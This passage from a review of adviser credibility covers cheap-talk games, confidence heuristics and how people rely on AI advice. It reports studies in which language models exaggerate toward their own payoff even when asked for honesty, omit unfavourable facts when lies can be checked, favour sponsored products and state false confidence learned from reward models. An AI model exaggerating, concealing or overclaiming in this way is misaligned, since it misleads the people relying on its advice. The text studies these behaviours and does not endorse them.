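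A third explanation emphasizes credulous advisees, since exaggerating helps an adviser only if somebody believes it. Cai and Wang tested whether deference to an expert makes advisees credulous by sometimes giving the adviser a wrong number. Advisees followed the messages almost as closely as before, with a correlation of 0.46 at a bias of 4, and Cai and Wang concluded that deference matters little. But the test was mild, because the adviser's number was still right 92% of the time, which left the adviser far better informed than the advisee. Blume, Lai and Lim suggest another reason for credulity, that taking messages at face value may be in people's interest in most situations and they carry the habit into a game where it is not.

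Of the three accounts, limited reasoning has the best support. It partly includes the third, because it starts from an advisee who believes everything. However, Cai and Wang found that a model in which people understand one another correctly but make random mistakes reproduced the correlations about as well.

### Language models in the adviser's role

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the adviser and collected 39,569 messages. In each prompt, they gave the model the true state to six decimal places, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one short message. They kept some prompts neutral, told the model in others to maximise its own payoff, and told it in the rest that accurate and honest communication was important. Four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

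The researchers divided the scale into 20 equal parts and measured the share of uncertainty about the correct part that a message removed, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. They excluded Llama-3.3-70B from the averages because 16% of its replies broke the required format. The table shows the averages for the other seven models. It also compares what an advisee would lose by believing an adviser who always reports the state plus the bias with the loss in the most informative equilibrium.

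| Bias | Information in the models' messages | Most that equilibrium allows | Advisee's loss from believing "state plus bias" | Advisee's loss in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.0016 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.0064 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0144 | 0.0352 |

The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as equilibrium allows, but they were not truthful. Every model reported the state exactly when there was no bias, but they mostly reported the state plus the bias when there was one. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. These figures include the prompts that asked for honesty, which did not stop the models from exaggerating.

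In the home-insurance example, a chatbot with a bias of 0.12 would recommend 0.62 to a customer who needs 0.50. The chatbot gains nothing from exaggerating if the customer knows the bias, subtracts 0.12 and buys the right amount, but a customer who doesn't know about it buys 0.62, as the insurer wanted. In general, the customer's error is the real bias minus the bias they assume, so someone who subtracts 0.05 buys 0.57 and someone who subtracts 0.20 buys 0.42. The correction works only if the chatbot doesn't expect it and exaggerate more to offset it.

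The models do the same as Cai and Wang's eight liars, who named the action they wanted as if the advisee would believe them. A dislike of lying with k = 1 would produce the same numbers, so the messages alone are not enough to determine which description is better.

Some of the models could have played more strategically. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four models without reasoning almost never did.

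The reasoning models may not have worked out the intervals themselves, because the formula is standard and was probably in their training data. As a check, the researchers told the models to use two more intervals than can exist. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and named a true equilibrium interval in 9% to 35% of its messages, which suggests that it was calculating at least some of the time. No other model did so in more than 2% of its messages. GPT-5.5 mostly complied, using labels such as "Interval 9".

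The models had no good reason to use the intervals unprompted. The advisee in this study was a statistical program that had learned what each message meant from a large sample of the adviser's messages. With such an advisee, exaggerating does not help the adviser, and being vague increases its loss. At a bias of 0.12, the adviser loses 0.0144 if it reveals everything and 0.0496 if it uses the equilibrium intervals. The hint about intervals increased the adviser's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

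### When the advisee can check some claims

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game in which one language model advises another that can check only some of its claims. The first model represents a job applicant, an insurance claimant or the seller of a used car, and is given 12 or 24 facts about the case, half of them checkable. The second model reads the first's message, checks a few of the claims, which lowers its own payoff, and estimates all the facts. The first model gains if the second overestimates certain facts, but is penalized if a check exposes a lie.

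The researchers then took one pair, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the adviser and GPT-5-mini as the advisee, and changed what the advisee could check. False claims rose sharply when it could check nothing. When it automatically saw the true value of anything the adviser mentioned, lies largely disappeared, but the adviser left out unfavourable facts. The advisee's estimates were most accurate with this automatic checking, less accurate with partial checking and least accurate with no checking. It also became more likely to disbelieve true claims when it could check less.

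In theory, an advisee can counter omissions by assuming the worst about anything left unsaid, which gives the adviser a reason to disclose all but the worst facts. This works less well when the adviser could have an innocent reason for staying silent, as in this game, which charged the adviser for each claim. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it shows that omissions can replace lies, but not how often other models would make that switch.

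### From the game to commercial advice

An information score near 1 means that a well-informed advisee could recover the truth from the message, even if the message was false. The models' high scores therefore don't show that they will give honest advice when a company instructs them to sell. A customer who took the models' numbers at face value would have bought what the adviser wanted.

The benchmark also gives no evidence about what the models would do when concealment benefits the adviser, because it never did with the benchmark's statistical advisee. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not include commercial prompts. Their advisee's responses were in effect based on the adviser's track record, which a customer talking to a shop's chatbot for the first time has not seen.

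The results look different where a model could gain by misleading. In the tournament that Mahmud and colleagues ran with partial checking, four of the five models exaggerated facts that the other side could not check, and only GPT-4.1-mini misstated nothing. In the flight-booking test described earlier, most models favoured the expensive sponsored flight. These results show that honesty in the abstract game does not guarantee honesty when selling, but they don't show that any one model behaves both ways, because the studies used different prompts and mostly different models.

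The correction that works in the game, subtracting a known bias from a number, is also hard to use in a shop, because advice like "I recommend the blue one" contains no number. The customer can only lower their belief that the recommendation is right, as in the earlier example with X and Y. Advisers in these games also never said how sure they were. Other experiments have tested how people respond when a human adviser states a level of confidence and then turns out to be wrong.

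## Confident human advisers, and what happens when they prove wrong

People tend to treat an adviser's certainty as a sign of knowledge. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) called this mental shortcut the confidence heuristic. In three experiments, they asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise.

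Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, describe a study in which two advisers always predicted the same direction, and both were right about 18 of 24 stocks. But when the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the extreme one gave it 80%. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so the extra 15 points were overconfidence. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) reports that two thirds of the participants would still rather have hired the extreme adviser. They thought he knew more and had been right more often.

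The preference has another possible explanation. Suppose the moderate adviser says 75% every time, the extreme one says 90%, and both are right about 18 of the 24 stocks. The extreme adviser's number is closer to the outcome for those 18 stocks and further away for only six. Someone who keeps score stock by stock will think the extreme adviser is better, although his average squared error is larger (0.21 compared with 0.19) because his six misses are so large. This can't fully explain why participants credited him with more correct predictions, since the two advisers' predictions always matched.

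People don't always prefer certainty. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes experiments by Gaertig and Simmons, who separated an adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice. "There is a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" is uncertain advice, but an adviser can give it with confidence. Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who lacked confidence, but they rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports experiments in which reflective thinkers judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones.

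### When accuracy is hidden, for sale or shown

Price and Stone's participants apparently had no financial stake in their choice of adviser, but Sah and colleagues rewarded accuracy with tickets for a $100 prize draw. Their participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers told them that the adviser, who was in fact fictional, had seen a full-body picture. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure on average, and hesitant ones about 30%. Some advisers of each kind were right about all five photographs, and the others were wrong about all five.

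The larger of two studies, with 377 participants, also varied what people could learn about the adviser's accuracy. One group found out after each photograph how close the adviser had been, and another never found out. A third group could find out by giving up one ticket, when they could earn at most two from a photograph. The table shows the average weight participants gave the advice.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
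|---|---|---|
| Shown after every photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available for one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Never available | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When the information was free, the advisers' accuracy mattered most. Participants gave a weight of 0.82 to advisers who were always right and 0.53 to those who were always wrong. Confident advisers had a small advantage, which could have been due to chance. When there was no information, participants followed confident advisers almost completely, whether the advisers were right or wrong. This may have been reasonable, because participants had no reason to suspect a conflict of interest.

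The participants who had to pay for information bought it only 22% of the time, and 56% never bought any. This may have been sensible, since the information cost half of what a photograph could earn and arrived after the final estimate, so it could only help with later photographs. But participants with a confident adviser bought it 0.63 times on average, compared with 1.58 times for those with a hesitant one. An advisee who takes "95% sure" at face value expects to learn little from checking, so an overconfident adviser is less likely to be found out.

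Participants who never paid gave the confident advisers a weight of 0.83 and the hesitant ones 0.42. Those who did pay gave the two almost equal weight, at 0.67 and 0.68. Participants chose whether to pay, though, so those who paid may have differed from the others from the start.

Sah and colleagues also asked participants to rate their adviser's credibility. With free information, confident advisers who were always wrong scored 2.39, compared with 2.98 for hesitant advisers who were always wrong and more than 4 for both kinds of accurate adviser. People therefore thought worse of an adviser who had been confidently wrong, but they did not clearly give that adviser's advice less weight. The smaller study, with 184 participants, gave the same result. After watching an adviser miss five times in a row, participants still gave the next pieces of advice a weight of 0.54, with no clear difference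 between confident and hesitant advisers. (The measure counts a move away from the advice as if it were a move towards it, so the true weight may be lower.)

Sah and colleagues conclude that advisers who suspect they are wrong should express less confidence. That is good advice for advisers who care about their reputation. But an adviser who only wants people to follow the current recommendation would have reason to express high confidence anyway, because in the same data it helped in two of the three conditions and did no clear harm in the other.

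### Why a confident error costs more credibility

The clearest evidence that confidence can backfire comes from experiments on witness credibility in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007). *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes one in which 48 students read a courtroom transcript with a witness who was either absolutely sure or uncertain. They found the sure witness more credible, but when the transcript also showed that the witness had been wrong about when a thief left the victim's room, they found the uncertain witness more credible.

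In the other experiment, 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. Participants believed the confident witness at first, but switched to the uncertain one after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. This error had nothing to do with the accident, so participants were using it to judge how much to trust the witness's confidence.

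A calculation shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a witness is equally likely to be careful or careless. When a careful witness says "I'm certain", they are right 95% of the time, while a careless one is right 60% of the time. A false "I'm certain" is eight times as likely to come from a careless witness as from a careful one. After hearing one, a juror should lower the chance that this witness is careful from 1/2 to 1/9, and the chance that their next "I'm certain" is true from 78% to 64%.

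Now suppose that "I think so" is right 60% of the time from a careful witness and 50% from a careless one. If the witness says "I think so" and is wrong, the chance that the witness is careful falls only from 1/2 to 4/9, and the juror's estimate that the next "I think so" is right falls by less than a percentage point. The drop is small because the juror already expected some errors from a hesitant witness.

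MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people presume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they learn how well the two match. The results of Sah and colleagues partly support this. Participants rated confident, accurate advisers as less credible when they couldn't see the advisers' accuracy than when they could, so the presumption was only partial. But they gave the advisers' advice about the same weight in both cases.

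### Confidence as a commitment

If people lose trust in advisers who are confidently wrong, then advisers take some risk when they express confidence. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, suggest that confident speakers accept a larger loss of reputation if their message proves unreliable, which gives listeners a reason to believe it. In their experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident person and were more likely to follow the confident one. After learning that the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident person more. Advisers they had followed for their confidence also lost more trust than advisers they had followed for their competence.

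Other experiments suggest that concern for reputation can restrain advisers. In *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), leaders with private information about an investment sometimes chose not to recommend it, even when recommending it could have been profitable, to protect their credibility. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) found little self-serving advice when advisers built reputations and clients used them to choose an adviser, as long as nobody disclosed the conflict of interest.

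The threat of losing trust deters overclaiming only if advisees notice errors, remember them and trace them to the adviser. Suppose a shopping assistant can earn $30 by sounding sure about a product that has a 40% chance of being unsuitable. If a customer catches it in a confident error, it loses $200 more in future commissions than it would for a hesitant error. If customers catch every error, the expected cost of overclaiming is $80, which exceeds the $30 gain. But if customers have only a 50% chance of noticing an error, a 50% chance of then remembering it and a 50% chance of then blaming the assistant, they catch one error in eight. The expected cost falls to $10, and the assistant gains by overclaiming.

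How advisers express confidence affects whether people hold it against them when they prove wrong. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) had 444 people choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a task. Some read a statement from each candidate about how well they had done in a practice round. Others watched videos in which the candidates talked about their backgrounds and showed confidence or caution only through posture and voice. At first, just over two thirds of each group chose the confident candidate. The researchers then revealed that both candidates had scored below average. Of those who had read the statements, 60% now chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of those who had watched the videos still chose the confident one.

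Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability, because a person with a relaxed posture has made no claim that a test score can contradict. In another of their experiments, all participants watched video of the same silent behaviour. Confident candidates lost their advantage when participants believed the video showed the candidates doing the task itself, but kept it when participants believed the candidates were rating products.

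However, the change in the first experiment came mainly from how people judged the cautious candidate. On a six-point scale, the confident candidate's rating fell by 1.6 points among people who read the statements and 1.3 among those who watched the videos. The cautious candidate's rating fell by 0.6 points in the videos but did not fall in the written statements, where he had correctly predicted a below-average score. So the experiment shows people rewarding accurate modesty at least as much as penalizing overconfidence.

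### How competition encourages overclaiming

Advisers who compete for clients have another reason to overclaim. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had participants try to sell their advice to others. Advisers were overconfident even when each was paired with a single customer, and their overconfidence helped them sell. They became even more overconfident when they had to compete with other advisers.

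Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a repost of a 2009 *New Scientist* report, describes an experiment by Moore. Over eight rounds, volunteers guessed people's weights from photographs and bought advice from one of four advisers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not the adviser's answer. The more confident advisers sold more from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers over the rounds. This trend disappeared when buyers could only take or leave the advice of a single adviser.

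Buyers in the later rounds tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger. Overclaiming remained profitable even though buyers noticed errors, remembered them and knew who had made them. To deter overclaiming, the penalty for errors must also outweigh the sales that confidence brings in. Competition increases those sales because a cautious adviser loses customers to a more confident rival.

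### Does an AI service face the same penalty?

The advisers in these experiments were people, or characters presented as people, so applying the results to AI services takes some inference. Whether users notice an AI system's errors depends on the subject. If a chatbot writes faulty code, the program may crash within seconds. But someone who buys the headphones it recommends will probably never learn whether another pair would have suited them better. Sponsors also have the most to gain from product recommendations. Users can often check an answer with some effort, much like the participants who had to give up a ticket to check, and most of those participants never did.

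Users may also forgive an error too easily, because a chatbot answers many simple questions correctly. In the witness example, five correct statements of "I'm certain" after one false one would raise the probability that the witness is careful back above one half. Restoring trust on this basis is reasonable if the witness is equally careful about everything, but not if a chatbot is well calibrated except where its operator earns a commission. The operator may also have replaced the model since the error, so users may not know whether the error is still relevant. Later experiments test how people learn from an AI adviser's errors over repeated conversations.

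Errors should be easier to trace to an AI service, because all its answers come under one name. But a disappointed customer may blame the manufacturer, or their own wording of the question. Much of a chatbot's apparent certainty comes from its fluent, assured tone. If users respond to this tone as people responded to posture in the videos, they may not hold the tone against the service when an answer is wrong. A stated percentage or confidence label would give them a more definite claim to check.

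When a chatbot's errors are spread across many users, one person's experience is a poor guide to how often it overclaims. Suppose it overclaims in one answer out of every 1,000. Someone who asks it 100 questions has only about a 10% chance of receiving such an answer, and may not recognise it. A million people who each ask 100 questions would receive about 100,000 of them, but only the operator could easily see the pattern. A large operator has a valuable reputation to lose if somebody collects and publishes these errors. Otherwise it risks losing only the few customers who notice one, and some of those may switch to a rival that sounds just as sure.

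## Confidence stated by AI systems: the logic-puzzle experiment and related studies

Some AI systems label their recommendations "high confidence" or "low confidence". Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how people use such labels when some are misleading.

### The logic-puzzle experiment

The 184 participants each worked on 20 multiple-choice logic puzzles with five options. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI system's answer and a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then keep or change their own answer. The researchers simulated the AI system and scripted its advice to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. The advice was still useful, because people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided.

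The confidence label matched the accuracy of the advice on eight of the 20 puzzles, with high confidence for right advice and low confidence for wrong advice. On seven puzzles the label was misleading, with high confidence for wrong advice or low confidence for right advice. The other five had a medium label. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by only 2 points on those with misleading labels.

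Fregosi and colleagues also measured two kinds of error. Automation bias means accepting wrong advice. To measure it, they took cases where the participant was right at first and the advice was wrong, and compared how often participants ended up wrong with how often they stayed right. Conservatism bias means rejecting right advice. Here they took cases where the participant was wrong at first and the advice was right, and compared how often participants stayed wrong with how often they ended up right. Both measures are ratios of odds. A value of 1 means the error was as common as a right final answer, and lower values are better.

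| Label | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | Rated usefulness (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

Participants who had the right answer usually kept it, even when the AI system stated high confidence in a wrong one, but they gave it up more often than when its stated confidence was medium or low. Low confidence had a larger effect in the other direction, because most participants who were wrong did not switch to the right answer when the system gave it with low confidence.

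### What the experiment can show

Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low confidence label, the label matched the accuracy of the AI's advice in eight, hardly better than chance. Participants still treated the labels as informative, much as people treat the confidence of human advisers. Someone who ignored the labels and copied every answer the AI gave would have solved half the puzzles.

Fregosi and colleagues call a confidence label "calibrated" when it fits a single answer, but calibration normally describes confidence across many answers. Their experiment shows that people who follow confident advice and disregard hesitant advice do well when the labels happen to be right and badly when the labels are wrong. It doesn't compare a well-calibrated AI system with a badly calibrated one, since every participant used the same system.

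Participants rated advice as slightly more useful when its stated confidence matched its accuracy, at 2.21 compared with 2.09. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed the mismatches. Some may instead have understood a puzzle well enough to recognise a wrong answer. The difference in rated usefulness between high-confidence and low-confidence advice was about five times as large as the difference between matched and mismatched advice. A company that adjusted its system to improve user ratings could therefore gain more by raising the stated confidence than by making it accurate.

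The design has other limits. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always came with the same advice and confidence label, so differences between the puzzles could explain part of the results. Those differences may be why participants accepted wrong advice less often with a medium label than with a low one. The researchers also avoided wrong or misleading advice in the first three puzzles to keep participants from distrusting the system too much, which may have encouraged them to believe the later labels. A stronger test would show different people the same puzzle and advice with different labels.

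Fregosi and colleagues discuss work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that making an AI system seem more confident than it was could improve users' accuracy. This makes sense if people give good advice too little weight. But exaggeration helps only when the advice is better than the user's own judgement, and a company that earns more when users follow the advice has a reason to exaggerate even when the advice is worse.

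### Confidence conveyed by wording and length

Chatbots usually convey confidence through their wording, without a label. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared users' impressions with how strongly the model favoured its answer. They calculated this from the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next word. Users normally don't see this measure.

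Participants read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The "calibration gap" is the researchers' term for the difference between how well the model's probabilities match its accuracy and how well people's estimates do.

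Part of this gap may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. A participant whose expectations came from easier, everyday questions would have overestimated the models here, even if those expectations were reasonable.

The choice of questions is less of a problem for the other main result, which concerns telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities contained useful information that their explanations did not convey. Steyvers described this in a UC Irvine announcement (2025) as a "disconnect between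 what LLMs know and what people think they know".

Participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

In another experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Participants' confidence followed the wording closely. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than an answer alone, but the long explanations did not make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

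The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, such as those where "I am not sure" came with a low probability. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers reanalyzed existing responses rather than testing a working chatbot, but the result suggests that matching wording to internal probability could give users some of the information they lack.

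The same wording can have different effects in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked three models to answer test questions with an expression of certainty or doubt. When GPT-4o used a strong expression such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Its overall error rate in English was about 19%, so its English answers were more likely to be right when it used a strong expression. This was not true of Llama 3.1 70B, which was wrong on 36% of the English answers it gave with strong expressions and 33% of all its English answers.

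The researchers also showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the system or look up the answer. When the opening expressed strong confidence, they relied on the system 66% of the time in English, 55% in French and 79% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but participants also took less notice of hedges in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging protected them less than it seemed to.

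Rathi and colleagues multiplied these reliance rates by the models' error rates to estimate how often people would rely on a confidently stated wrong answer. For GPT-4o, the estimate is about 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the reliance and error rates come from different questions, and people may be better at spotting some errors than others.

They also report that people rely on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", even more than on answers that express strong certainty, and that models rarely mention their confidence unless asked. A plain answer can therefore persuade users as well as "I'm certain" does, but if it is wrong, they can't fault the chatbot for claiming to be confident.

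### How AI advice affects people's sense of what they know

Advice can also change how people judge their own work. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In the second of two studies, they randomly assigned 300 participants to plan with or without advice that GPT-4 had written. The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from the advice for each event.

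Plans made with advice were more complete, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer compared with 44% without it. But participants with advice included only 18% of the removed steps, compared with 25% for those without it. A detailed answer seems to have made people less likely to look for what was missing. That would help an adviser that leaves out unfavourable facts, as Grok 4.1 Fast did in the game described earlier.

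Participants who received advice became more confident in the AI system. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice also made people more confident in themselves, but the evidence for this is weaker. Once participants' initial confidence is taken into account, advice made no difference to their self-confidence on average. It slightly raised self-confidence among people who started out unsure and slightly lowered it among those who started out sure.

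*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a larger effect. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

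In one experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while saying "I don't know" cost nothing. The researchers reminded them of this before every question. Participants with access to AI advice could choose whether to see it.

| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice, unpaid | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI advice available, unpaid | 2% | 11% | 87% |
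| No AI advice, paid | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI advice available, paid | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when unpaid, and gave more right answers. But they were still far less willing to say "I don't know" than people without AI advice. On these figures, paid participants lost about 6 cents per question with AI advice available and half a cent without it. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically. In another of the experiments, paid participants reported an average confidence of 74 out of 100 with AI advice available and 38 without it.

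The fall in "I don't know" answers isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who thinks the AI system is right more than half the time should answer when it offers a suggestion, and participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had chosen questions it would get wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, but it may well have seemed reliable to them. Access to advice also reduced the number of right answers, which is stronger evidence of a problem because it means some people missed questions they would otherwise have got right. The experiment shows how people behave when a plausible answer is wrong and the system gives them no reason to doubt it. It doesn't measure how much harm AI advice does on average, since the researchers also found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly.

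### Why AI systems can sound surer than they should

Language models begin by learning to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern. If a person's birthday appears only once, say in an obituary, a model may not learn it reliably but can still produce a plausible date. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a well-calibrated model, meaning one that assigns realistic probabilities, will have an error rate on such facts of at least roughly the share that appear only once in training. According to the paper, models are fairly well calibrated at this stage. Later training can change how they express uncertainty.

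In later training, developers use a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and adjust the chatbot to earn high scores from it. If raters prefer answers that hedge less, or the reward model scores those answers higher, the chatbot learns to hedge less, including when it is likely to be wrong.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found signs that raters dislike doubt in data used to train models on human feedback. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.0% of the answers raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Raters didn't favour expressions of certainty over plain answers, so they seem to have disliked doubt more than they liked certainty. The half-point difference is small, but training can amplify it by repeatedly favouring the wording that scores higher. Models trained on human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while models without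 this training did the opposite.

Reward models can prefer confident answers more strongly than the raters do. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models tended to favour answers followed by a high confidence score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers in which the correct answer expressed uncertainty and the incorrect one did not. On mathematics problems, the models preferred the correct answer in only 25% to 47% of pairs. They did better on some other sets of questions, and a correction proposed in the paper raised the range for mathematics to between 51% and 78%. Without such a correction, a chatbot trained with one of these reward models could score higher for a confident wrong answer than for a correct answer that expresses uncertainty.

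Standard tests also reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right would average 0.2 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it scores higher if it always guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* examined ten influential tests and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Developers use test results to choose between models and training methods, so the scoring affects how chatbots behave even if nobody trains them on the tests directly.

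The paper illustrates this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It also reports a test in which the instructions said that abstaining would earn nothing.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that abstaining earns nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

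When the prompt didn't mention scoring, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but also gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Telling GPT-5-mini that abstaining earned nothing raised its accuracy by about 6 percentage points and its error rate by about 56. The same model could therefore answer cautiously or recklessly depending on its instructions, such as a company's system prompt.

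### How well calibrated recent models are

The same paper tested four leading models in February 2026. The table shows their results on SimpleQA when scoring was not mentioned. The figures are calculated from the published scores and rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

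These results alone don't show overconfidence, because a model might guess when nothing discourages it. So the researchers also told the models that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75% or 90%, respectively. The models abstained more often as the credit for abstaining rose, but at both levels all four would have scored higher by never answering.

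This suggests strong overconfidence, though the models may also have applied the rule poorly to their own estimates. The questions were hard, and developers have released newer models since, so today's chatbots may have different error rates in ordinary use.

Tests that ask models to state their confidence support the same conclusion. The paper reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, most models on the leaderboard in mid-2025 had calibration errors above 70%, and none answered more than 30% of the questions correctly. Accuracy on such tests can rise quickly, but greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration.

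### How incentives can differ when nobody intends to mislead

This can happen without any developer wanting its chatbot to deceive people. Raters choose the answers that look best to them, test designers use a simple score, and developers try to do well on both. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that the resulting system produces what looks like knowledge because that earns rewards. The paper presents no new data, but the results from reward models support its argument.

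The effect on users can resemble that of a conflict of interest. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their insurance covers a repair, and they would lose three times as much by acting on a wrong answer as they would gain from a right one. If the chatbot has a 40% chance of being right and a right answer is worth 1, acting on its answer has an expected value of 0.4 − 3 × 0.6, or −1.4. The user would rather hear "I don't know" unless the chance of being right is above 75%. On a standard test, where wrong answers score zero, the same guess has an expected value of +0.4. Training that rewards high test scores therefore favours guessing even when the user would be better off hearing "I don't know".

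Correcting this can put a developer at a disadvantage. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested a simple safeguard in which a model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from 28% to about 9%, but also reduced right answers from 71% to 61%. Many users would accept that trade-off, but a developer that adopted the safeguard would see its model fall in a ranking based on accuracy. Although the most visible scores don't reward caution, developers do have other reasons to reduce errors, including their reputation, and according to the paper, error rates have fallen substantially since the early models.

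The seller in the cheap-talk model changes its message when it expects the customer to discount it, but a chatbot that is overconfident because of its training won't necessarily do this. A user who knows the chatbot's track record can therefore correct for its overconfidence. This correction stops working if the developer changes the model, or trains it on which answers users accept, since that training would reward the chatbot for overcoming their doubts.

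A chatbot can be overconfident and also serve a seller's interests. A retailer that tells a chatbot to favour a product doesn't need to tell it to sound sure, because training may already have made the chatbot sound that way. The customer then gets the same confident tone whether the recommendation is based on good evidence, a guess or the retailer's instructions.

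## Repeated conversations with an AI adviser that is right, mixed or always wrong

Users can correct for an adviser's overconfidence only if they know how often it is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether people learn this by talking to a chatbot. Each participant had five conversations with the same adviser.

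### How the experiments worked

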